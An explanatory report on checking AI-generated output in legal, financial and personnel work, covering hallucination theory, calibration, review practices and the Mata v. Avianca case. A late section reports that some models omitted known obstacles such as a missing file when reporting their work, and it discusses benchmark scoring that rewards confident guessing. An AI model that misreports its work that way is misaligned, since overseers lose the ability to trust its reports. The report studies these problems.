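# Human review of AI-generated work in law, finance and personnel decisions

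## What counts as an unverified output, and what human review means

Human review of AI-generated work means that a person examines an AI system's output, and can change or reject it, before anyone relies on it. These systems are mostly language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write new text on request. Lawyers use them to draft court filings, financial advisers and accountants use them for recommendations and tax returns, and employers use them to screen applicants and appraise staff. The writing is fluent whether or not it is right, so a reader can't identify a false sentence by its style. This is a large part of why courts, regulators and some AI companies want a person to review the output first.

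Unverified output is text from a model that no person or independent system has compared with the facts or sources it depends on. Most of a draft may well be true, but nobody knows which parts until somebody compares them with something outside the model, and rereading the draft for tone doesn't do that. People often skip this check or don't do it carefully enough. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing from year to year.

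### From prompt to client

In an invented case, the owner of a furniture company wants to dismiss a sales manager and asks her lawyer whether this would be legal and what it would cost. The lawyer uploads the manager's personnel file and pay records to a legal research tool that runs on a language model, and asks for a memo. The memo contains a rule about withholding unpaid bonuses, with a citation to an appeal court decision. It also contains a figure of $20,200 for twelve weeks' notice pay and a conclusion that the manager has performed poorly.

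Errors can enter before the model writes anything, and a person can catch them at that stage. If the pay records leave out the commission for March, the memo will too. Only a person who knows the business is likely to notice. The model can also prevent errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer or responding "I don't know". Useful abstention depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred claims, about eighty of them are true. A lawyer could use these confidence levels to decide which sentences to check first.

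Legal tools usually use retrieval, in which software picks out documents that seem relevant to the question and the model writes an answer from the question and those documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, compares this to an open-book exam. The software can still pick the wrong documents. When the researchers asked one tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real opinion by a different judge.

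At the writing step the model can produce a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines the term in nearly the same way, as "plausible falsehoods". If the appeal court decision in the memo doesn't exist, the citation is a hallucination. If the decision exists but concerns holiday pay, the citation is misgrounded, meaning that it refers to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. The claim may still be true. *Hallucination-Free?* gives the example of a correct statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.

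The term "hallucination" has no settled definition, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) observes. *Hallucination-Free?* counts misgrounded citations, which cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, as hallucinations. LexisNexis, however, advertised its tool's linked citations as "hallucination-free", which was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents. A law firm buying such a product has to ask the seller which definition it is using.

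Next the product adds a line under the memo saying that AI can make mistakes. This is a disclaimer, a general notice that an output may be wrong or is not professional advice. Because it applies equally to every sentence, it doesn't help the lawyer find the bad one. Disclosure means telling the affected person that AI was used. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets conditions for the AI company's customers, requires disclosure for several uses, including legal advice to an individual. Neither a disclaimer nor a disclosure changes the memo. Software could also run a database lookup at this stage, which would stop most invented cases, as Verma notes in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026).

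The lawyer then reads the memo. He is a qualified reviewer, someone with the training to judge the output and the licence the law requires for the work. He can check the memo by opening the appeal court decision and multiplying the manager's weekly pay of $1,850 by twelve, which gives $22,200, or $2,000 more than the memo's figure. He can also skim the two well-written pages and forward them without checking the decision or the figure.

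If he forwards them, the owner is the last person who can stop the errors from taking effect. She might remember the March commission, but she has little basis for doubting the citation. Once she dismisses the manager, withholds the bonus and pays $20,200, the errors have consequences that can only be repaired.

### Trust and reliance

The owner's action was reliance, which means acting on or adopting an output. Because the output was wrong, it was also overreliance. Rejecting a correct output is under-reliance. Real outputs are harder to classify because an answer can be partly right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies this as a particular difficulty with language models. For example, the memo may have the length of the notice period right but the total wrong.

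Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. A person can distrust a tool and still use it because nothing else is available. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) heard this from computer science students. One called AI terrible at maths but said it was the only option at two in the morning. The same students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish. The researchers conducted only eight interviews and did not observe the students' habits directly, so the study shows how a gap between trust and reliance can arise but gives little evidence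 of how common it is.

Questionnaires still have some value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that a three-item trust scale predicted how far people intended to rely on a system. But people don't always act as they intend, and a professional who reports low trust may still forward an AI-generated memo unchecked at the end of a long day.

An experiment that records only final answers can't show whether the AI's advice changed anyone's mind. Suppose the lawyer ends up with the wrong figure of $20,200. He may have worked out $22,200 himself and dropped it when he saw the memo, or he may have made the same mistake on his own. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore had participants decide alone, see the AI's advice, and decide again. Researchers can then calculate how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out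 right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, however, which limits what the results can establish about lawyers and accountants.

Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. The lawyer who accepts $20,200 makes the first mistake, and the lawyer who never asks about March, because the memo doesn't mention it, makes the second. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person has to answer for the result. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human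 overseers to "remain aware" of the bias.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk that people will rely on a model's confident errors by multiplying how often the model is confidently wrong by how often people rely on confident answers. In its experiments, people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. If a model is confidently wrong one time in ten, the risk is 0.65 × 0.10, or 6.5%. This calculation assumes that people accept wrong confident answers as readily as right ones. A competent reviewer should accept fewer of the wrong ones, but whether they do depends on what the review involves.

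### Four activities called human review

"Human review" can mean at least four jobs. Checking claims and approving a document normally happen before anyone relies on the output, while reconsidering a decision and auditing a sample usually happen afterward.

Checking each factual claim against a source is the slowest of the four kinds of review, and the only one that verifies the whole document. The checker opens the source and decides whether it supports the claim. For a citation, the checker also confirms that the reference is accurate. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real filings into five kinds. Two (a case that doesn't exist, and a case name attached to another case's reference) can mostly be found by looking up the citation. The other three (a wrong page, an altered quotation, and a misstatement of what the court held) require somebody to read the decision.

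To measure how much harder the reading is, Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and corrupted some by substituting an unrelated case and others by changing only the page number. Verma then asked fourteen configurations of AI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, whether each citation supported its sentence. The models caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs, typically because they accepted a page on the right topic. These are the error rates of software, and newer models may do better, but they show that the difficulty lies in checking the specific page. Three legal analysts also labelled 23 citations from each collection and matched the intended answers 88% and 84% of the time, disagreeing with the answer key on about one citation in seven.

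Finding a source that supports the sentence may not be enough. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a federal rule cited for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule is real and on topic, but the statement is too broad because the deadline is longer when the United States is a party. Claim-by-claim checking also covers only what the memo says, so it misses omissions such as the March commission.

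Approving a document before release is a different job, though the same person may do both. *2210. Communications with the Public*, a rule from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, requires a qualified principal of the firm to approve each "retail communication" before the firm uses it. The term covers roughly anything that goes to more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days. An experienced approver will catch a promise that the firm should never make, a missing risk or a misleading tone. The firm must also record who approved the document and when, so that somebody answers for it. But an approver who reads only the document, and not its sources, will pass a plausible false figure, and the signature doesn't show whether the approver checked the sources.

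Reconsidering a decision about a person starts from the outcome. The sales manager contests the dismissal, and somebody with authority looks at the case again. This can bring in facts that the memo never contained, such as that the two bad quarters coincided with medical leave, so it can catch a wrong decision even when every written statement was true. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, therefore lists accessible appeals as a separate item. Appeals don't help people who never learn why they lost or who can't face the process.

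Human review also fails when the reviewer has no real power. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no authority to change how the algorithm was applied. Formal authority may not be enough either. The EDPS points out that reviewers hesitate to overrule a system for fear that it will later prove right.

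An organisation can learn how well its whole process works by auditing a sample afterwards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditing American listed companies, gives an example in *AS 2315*. An auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the total, so the auditor projects overstatements of $60,000 across all the items. A law firm could estimate its rate of bad citations in the same way, and might find that one tool or department produces most of them.

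The audit comes too late for the furniture company, and a sample with no errors can mislead. If 20 of 1,000 memos contain a serious error, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of including none of them. A bigger sample reduces that risk, but the auditor may still examine an error and fail to recognise it. The PCAOB treats this as a separate risk that remains even when the auditor examines every item. Sampling recorded items also can't reveal an item that nobody recorded. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents when checking whether sales are missing from the books.

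### Why law, finance and personnel work differ

All four jobs are easier when there is something definite to compare the output with, and the three things in the memo differ in how far they allow such a comparison.

A reader can look up a legal citation to check that the decision exists and that the quotation appears on the cited page. Deciding whether it supports the argument takes legal judgement, but lawyers who disagree can at least refer to the same text. The practical obstacle is often access. Liu and colleagues stress that people without a lawyer may have no subscription to the commercial databases.

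A reviewer can check a financial figure by recomputing it. For example, twelve weeks' pay at $1,850 a week is $22,200. Recomputing catches faulty arithmetic but not faulty inputs, so a reviewer who starts from the wrong weekly wage will confirm the wrong total. It also works only for figures about the present and the past. A reviewer can examine the method and assumptions behind a forecast of next year's return, but there is no correct value to check it against yet.

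Often no single source can confirm a judgement about a worker. Records can confirm sales totals, attendance and the dates of earlier warnings, but the conclusion that the manager "has performed poorly" goes beyond them, and another person's opinion is an unreliable check. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) estimated how consistently different supervisors rate the same workers' overall performance, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The figure was 0.61 for ratings collected for research and 0.45 for those collected for administrative purposes. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) reports 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and advises against using one average for all work. These figures are all well below 1, so when a reviewer disagrees with a model about the sales manager, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. The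 reviewer can correct the facts used in the judgement, ask whether the criteria fit the job, and check whether colleagues with similar records received similar treatment.

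## Why language models make confident statements nobody has checked

Language models tend to give a definite answer where a careful colleague would say "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how developers train and test models. Developers first train a model to imitate a huge body of text, which lacks some of the facts the model will later need. They then compare models on tests that give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and revises a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when the preprint came out.

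In November 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude described a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a request for more context.

### What a model can't learn from text

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

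Pretraining text doesn't label statements as true or false, so the model learns whatever follows a pattern. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this with sorting pet photos. Given enough labelled photos, software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photos will teach it to predict each pet's birthday.

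Training text also contains falsehoods, which models sometimes repeat. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text to show that a base model would make errors even then.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

Their proof links writing to a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid: given a finished statement, decide whether it is valid or contains an error. Any language model can do this task in a rough way, because it assigns a probability to every text it might write. The researchers pick a cut-off and treat the model as accepting the texts above it and rejecting the rest. They then prove that a model that often misjudges statements in this test must also often write false ones:

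err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts, and E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each set. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- err is the probability that a text the model writes belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid questions that the model gets wrong. Half of the test consists of valid texts, as common in the test as they are in the source of the training text. The other half consists of texts drawn at random from E. The model accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|.
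- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of the training source that those texts make up.

Suppose the training source consists of statements of 1,000 people's birthdays, all equally common. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200, so for each of those 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones, so the cut-off is 1/364,000.

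The model gives each birthday it has learned a probability of 1/1,000, far above the cut-off. It gives each possible date for the other 200 people a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cut-off, so it rejects all of those dates, including the correct ones. The rejected correct dates make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The ratio |V|/|E| is about 0.3%, and δ is zero because the accepted statements have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the source. The bound is therefore 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's true error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%, because it writes about the 200 people a fifth of the time and gets the date right once in 365 tries.

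The general proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model accepts a false text, it gives that text a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|. That probability is more than twice the text's weight in the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the model rejects valid texts, it gives them probabilities at or below the cut-off. A calibrated model produces texts in this range about as often as they occur in the source. When errors greatly outnumber valid texts, valid texts can account for only a little of this output, so most of it must be false.

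This δ is narrower than calibration in the everyday sense of stated confidence matching accuracy, since it compares two totals at a single cut-off. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the totals differed, scaling the accepted probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining adjusts the model to improve them. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but has a very large δ, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

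### Facts that appear only once

It is easier to count how often a fact appears in the training text than to list what a model has failed to learn. Kalai and colleagues use such counts with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't seen before. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species are still missing from her list.

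The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text. A base model should therefore get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Base models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear in the text many times.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an algorithm that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and errs only on facts it has never seen. Its error rate is still close to the share of facts that appear once, so those facts aren't necessarily the ones a model gets wrong.

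The "at least 20%" also leaves out some correction terms. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0%. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. The rule of thumb is therefore accurate for very large collections but rough for small ones. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship.

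Fabricated references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, even though few references should appear only once in the training text, since authors, publishers and libraries mention the same book or article in many places. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause is instead a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. In law, the theorem about rare facts could apply to an obscure trial-court order, which may well appear only once in the training text, but it doesn't explain why a model would garble a leading case that hundreds of later decisions cite.

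Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 every time. Models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps before answering, spelled out the word and got the right answer, 1. A better model can avoid this type of error, but it can't deduce a person's birthday if nobody wrote it down.

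### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Post-training reduces hallucination. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said in a talk on the paper that post-training could in principle eliminate it. In the paper, Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucination that remains to the tests developers use to choose between models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors. A model can therefore score higher by making something up than by admitting it doesn't know.

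The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading a guess scores 0.3 on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a one-in-a-thousand guess beats a blank. Kalai and colleagues propose instead that the question should state a confidence threshold, t, and a matching penalty of t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns none. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3, and the same guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

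| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 30% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, and abstaining earns 0, then an answer held with confidence c scores c − (1−c) × t/(1−t) on average. This is above zero only when c is greater than t, so a model maximizes its average score by answering when its confidence is above t and abstaining when it is below.

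Ranking language models by accuracy can favour the one that is worse at guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, so its lower score on the ordinary test reflected how often it declined to answer.

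### The abstention experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether stating the scoring rule would change which method looks better. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first one. Otherwise it abstains.

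In the table, the number before each arrow is for ordinary answers and the number after it is for the two-answer method. The error rates were calculated by subtracting the paper's published scores.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Errors, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score, told that errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
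| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question stated no rule, the check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, the two-answer method did best at every penalty the researchers tried. Part of that result comes from a change they made when the instructions were to always guess. Abstaining made no sense there, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

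Telling the models about the penalty for errors improved their scores even without the check. With one point deducted for each error, GPT-5's ordinary answers scored 0.05 when the prompt left out this rule and 0.18 when the prompt included it. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. A lawyer could easily add a similar instruction to a prompt.

But the check only compares the model's answers with each other and does not verify them, so it misses any error the model repeats. Between 9% and 20% of all the questions still ended in a wrong answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these rates are weak evidence of how well a current product would perform for a firm.

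### What retrieval fixes and leaves broken

Retrieval helps most with the rare facts that pretraining handles worst. A model could not have learned the furniture company's payroll from public text, but it can copy a salary from a pay record it is given. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, but it also points out that right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess over "I don't know" when a search finds nothing useful. Search doesn't necessarily prevent miscalculations either.

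The memo on the sales manager's dismissal could be wrong even if the software searches for sources first. The software might retrieve the company's 2019 staff handbook, which a 2024 edition has replaced. The memo would then be wrong even if the model summarised the old bonus rule accurately. Or the software might find the right court decision and the model might summarise it incorrectly. For example, if the court allowed employers to withhold a bonus unless the contract guarantees one, the memo might leave out the exception for guaranteed bonuses.

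The model can also produce a misgrounded citation, which attaches a real source to a claim that came from somewhere else. For example, it might write that an employer needn't give reasons for withholding a bonus, then cite a court decision that is about bonuses but doesn't discuss reasons. The claim would come from similar sentences in many of its training texts.

A reviewer who opens the cited source will find the missing "unless" and the unsupported sentence about reasons, but not the outdated handbook, because the memo matches the handbook. To catch that problem, the reviewer has to ask whether a better source exists. Commercial legal research tools use retrieval and still make errors. The section on legal work gives the error rates.

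### Fluency, confidence and calibration

A language model's false sentences read as well as its true ones because of how it learns. Grammar recurs in every document, so a model can write well about a person whose birthday it has never seen. In the example with 1,000 people, it writes the same sentence about everyone and changes only the name and date, so readers can't tell from the prose which 800 statements are correct.

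Precise detail isn't a much better guide to accuracy. On a test question about a date, a model can earn a point for "September 30" but not for "sometime in autumn", even if it has good grounds only for the season. Some benchmarks also use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct. A developer who optimises for such scores may produce a model that gives too much detail.

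A model's internal probabilities can be more informative than its wording. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints two of OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, meaning its probabilities closely matched how often it was right. Its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. This is unsurprising, since post-training no longer optimises only for the next-word predictions that made the base model calibrated. However, the charts cover only the probabilities that a 2023 model gave to the answer letters A to D, and a lawyer's memo doesn't include such probabilities.

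The abstention experiment provides newer evidence. When the penalty for an error was 3 points, the ordinary answers of all four models scored below zero in total. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were therefore right, although the stated rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The same was true with a 9-point penalty, where the threshold was 90%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. A lawyer who asks for "only points you are 90% sure of" may therefore get a more selective memo with well under 90% of its points correct.

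Good calibration wouldn't be enough. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless. A reviewer needs a model whose confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, and which shows that confidence. The preprint cites research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its statements were true, so some of this information exists. Readers can use it only if a product displays it, and how they respond to expressed doubt is a separate question.

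### Is hallucination inevitable?

According to Kalai and colleagues, the theorem does not mean that every language model must hallucinate, because a model can abstain. They describe a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound applies to models with a small δ, as base models have after ordinary pretraining, and post-training can increase δ.

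OpenAI adds in its summary that a model doesn't need to be large to recognise its limits. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Abstaining avoids errors but leaves more questions unanswered. GPT-5-mini declined almost two-thirds of the SimpleQA questions, and a research assistant that did the same would soon annoy its users. The preprint also cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. "Not inevitable" therefore means only that developers can reduce errors by having models decline more questions. It does not establish how many questions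 a model could decline and still be useful.

The incentive part of the argument also has less support than the mathematical part. The experiment shows that a stated scoring rule makes one particular method look better. Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the new rules and measure whether it hallucinated less, so the effect on training remains a prediction. The theory also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and scored below o4-mini on accuracy. The release suggests that accuracy tables influence what developers build but don't fully determine it.

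Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The furniture company's lawyer asks for a memo and expects the tool to treat a false citation as worse than a missing one. A test without a stated rule is closer to that situation. It could measure whether a model accounts for the seriousness of errors without being told, but someone would first have to decide how serious each error is.

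The theory also fits long documents poorly. The theorem counts a text as an error if it contains even one falsehood, and the proposed scoring allows only right, wrong or "I don't know". If a memo makes 40 independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being true, there is only a 45% chance that all of them are. A lawyer would rather have the sound claims, with the doubtful ones marked, than no memo at all. Scoring that rewards this would have to grade each claim separately and penalize a wrong page number less than a nonexistent case.

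### Evidence from late 2026

Models have improved much since these experiments, but the newest ones still fall short on work that has no answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges them by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

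A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published hand-graded results for six models, and none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a law firm that chose between them by benchmark would have missed the gap. The scores measure how much of each task a model did properly, not how often it made false statements, and one research group's tasks may not resemble tax returns or employment advice. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about letting a model grade its own memo.

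OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, have a different weakness in how they report on their own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the summary from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the two models, which it released in November. Both performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the difference appeared in two tests, where the obstacles included a missing file. The system card has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

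The theorem about rare facts doesn't cover this behaviour. A model that leaves out a known obstacle already has the relevant information, so better calibration about birthdays or court decisions wouldn't necessarily help. Direct instructions seem to help. OpenAI reports that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

In the dismissal case, the tool might fail to open the file with the March pay records and write the memo from the other months' records without mentioning the failure. To find the gap, the lawyer would have to compare the list of files the tool opened with the list of files the client sent.

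## Checking duties in legal work

A lawyer has to check an AI-generated memo before using it, but which rules require the check depends on where the text goes. For example, if a furniture company's lawyer uses a memo about a sales manager only to advise the owner, professional rules on competent work require the check. If the manager sues and the lawyer copies the memo's paragraph on bonuses into a brief, court rules also apply, and a judge can fine him for citing a decision that doesn't exist.

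### The outputs and the rules behind them

Most of the American rules are older than language models. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers in federal civil cases. As Judge P. Kevin Castel quoted it in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, anyone who signs or files a paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious case for changing it, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule applies to "an attorney or unrepresented party", so it includes people without a lawyer. Since 1993 it has also covered "later advocating" the paper. If a lawyer learns in June that a cited case is fake and still argues from it in July, the July argument breaks the rule, even if the original filing was an honest mistake.

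Rule 11 rarely covers letters of advice or contracts, because lawyers don't file letters of advice with a court and most contracts never reach one. The duty to check these documents comes from each state's professional rules, most of which follow models from the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest lawyers' organisation in the country. These rules require competent work, honesty towards courts and supervision of assistants. In July 2024 the ABA applied its model rules to generative AI (GAI) in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory, though judges cite it. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes two of the opinion's main points: the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", and managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI use in their firms.

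The amount of checking required can vary greatly between tasks. Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. This is like a sampling audit done at the start of the job, and it can also miss rare errors. Lawyers have no such allowance for court filings. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit told lawyers to examine "the accuracy of every citation".

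UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules so that every filing must confirm that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This wording specifies what must be checked, so a lawyer who never looked up a cited case has plainly not complied. Under Rule 11, by contrast, a judge decides afterwards whether an inquiry was reasonable. But the quoted Florida wording doesn't require lawyers to check whether a case supports the argument, and it doesn't mention facts.

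| Output | What the lawyer has to check | Main source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Court filing | The arguments have support in law and the facts have support in evidence | Rule 11 in federal civil cases; the duty of honesty towards the court |
| Citation | The authority exists, the reference is right and the decision still stands | The same duties; in Florida courts, also the 2026 rule |
| Quotation | The words appear in the source | The same duties |
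| Advice to a client | The law and the figures are right for this client | The duty of competence, as Opinion 512 applies it |
| Contract | The terms match what the client agreed | The duty of competence, as Opinion 512 applies it |

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

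Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practised only in state courts and wasn't admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the papers. Their firm's research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine".

His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the treaty's time limit for filing suit. The reply supported that position but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for "specific holdings in federal cases" and for "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. He worded every one of these prompts as if helpful cases existed, but the most useful answer would have been that ChatGPT had none to cite.

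Schwartz tried to look up one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. Castel's opinion doesn't establish whether Schwartz searched before the first filing or only before a later one, but either way he cited the case to the court without disclosing the failed search. LoDuca read the draft for "flow" and grammar, opened none of the cases and signed under penalty of perjury, and the firm filed it on March 1.

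Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel also searched without success, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. On April 25 LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with copies or excerpts of all but one. According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, ChatGPT had generated these texts too.

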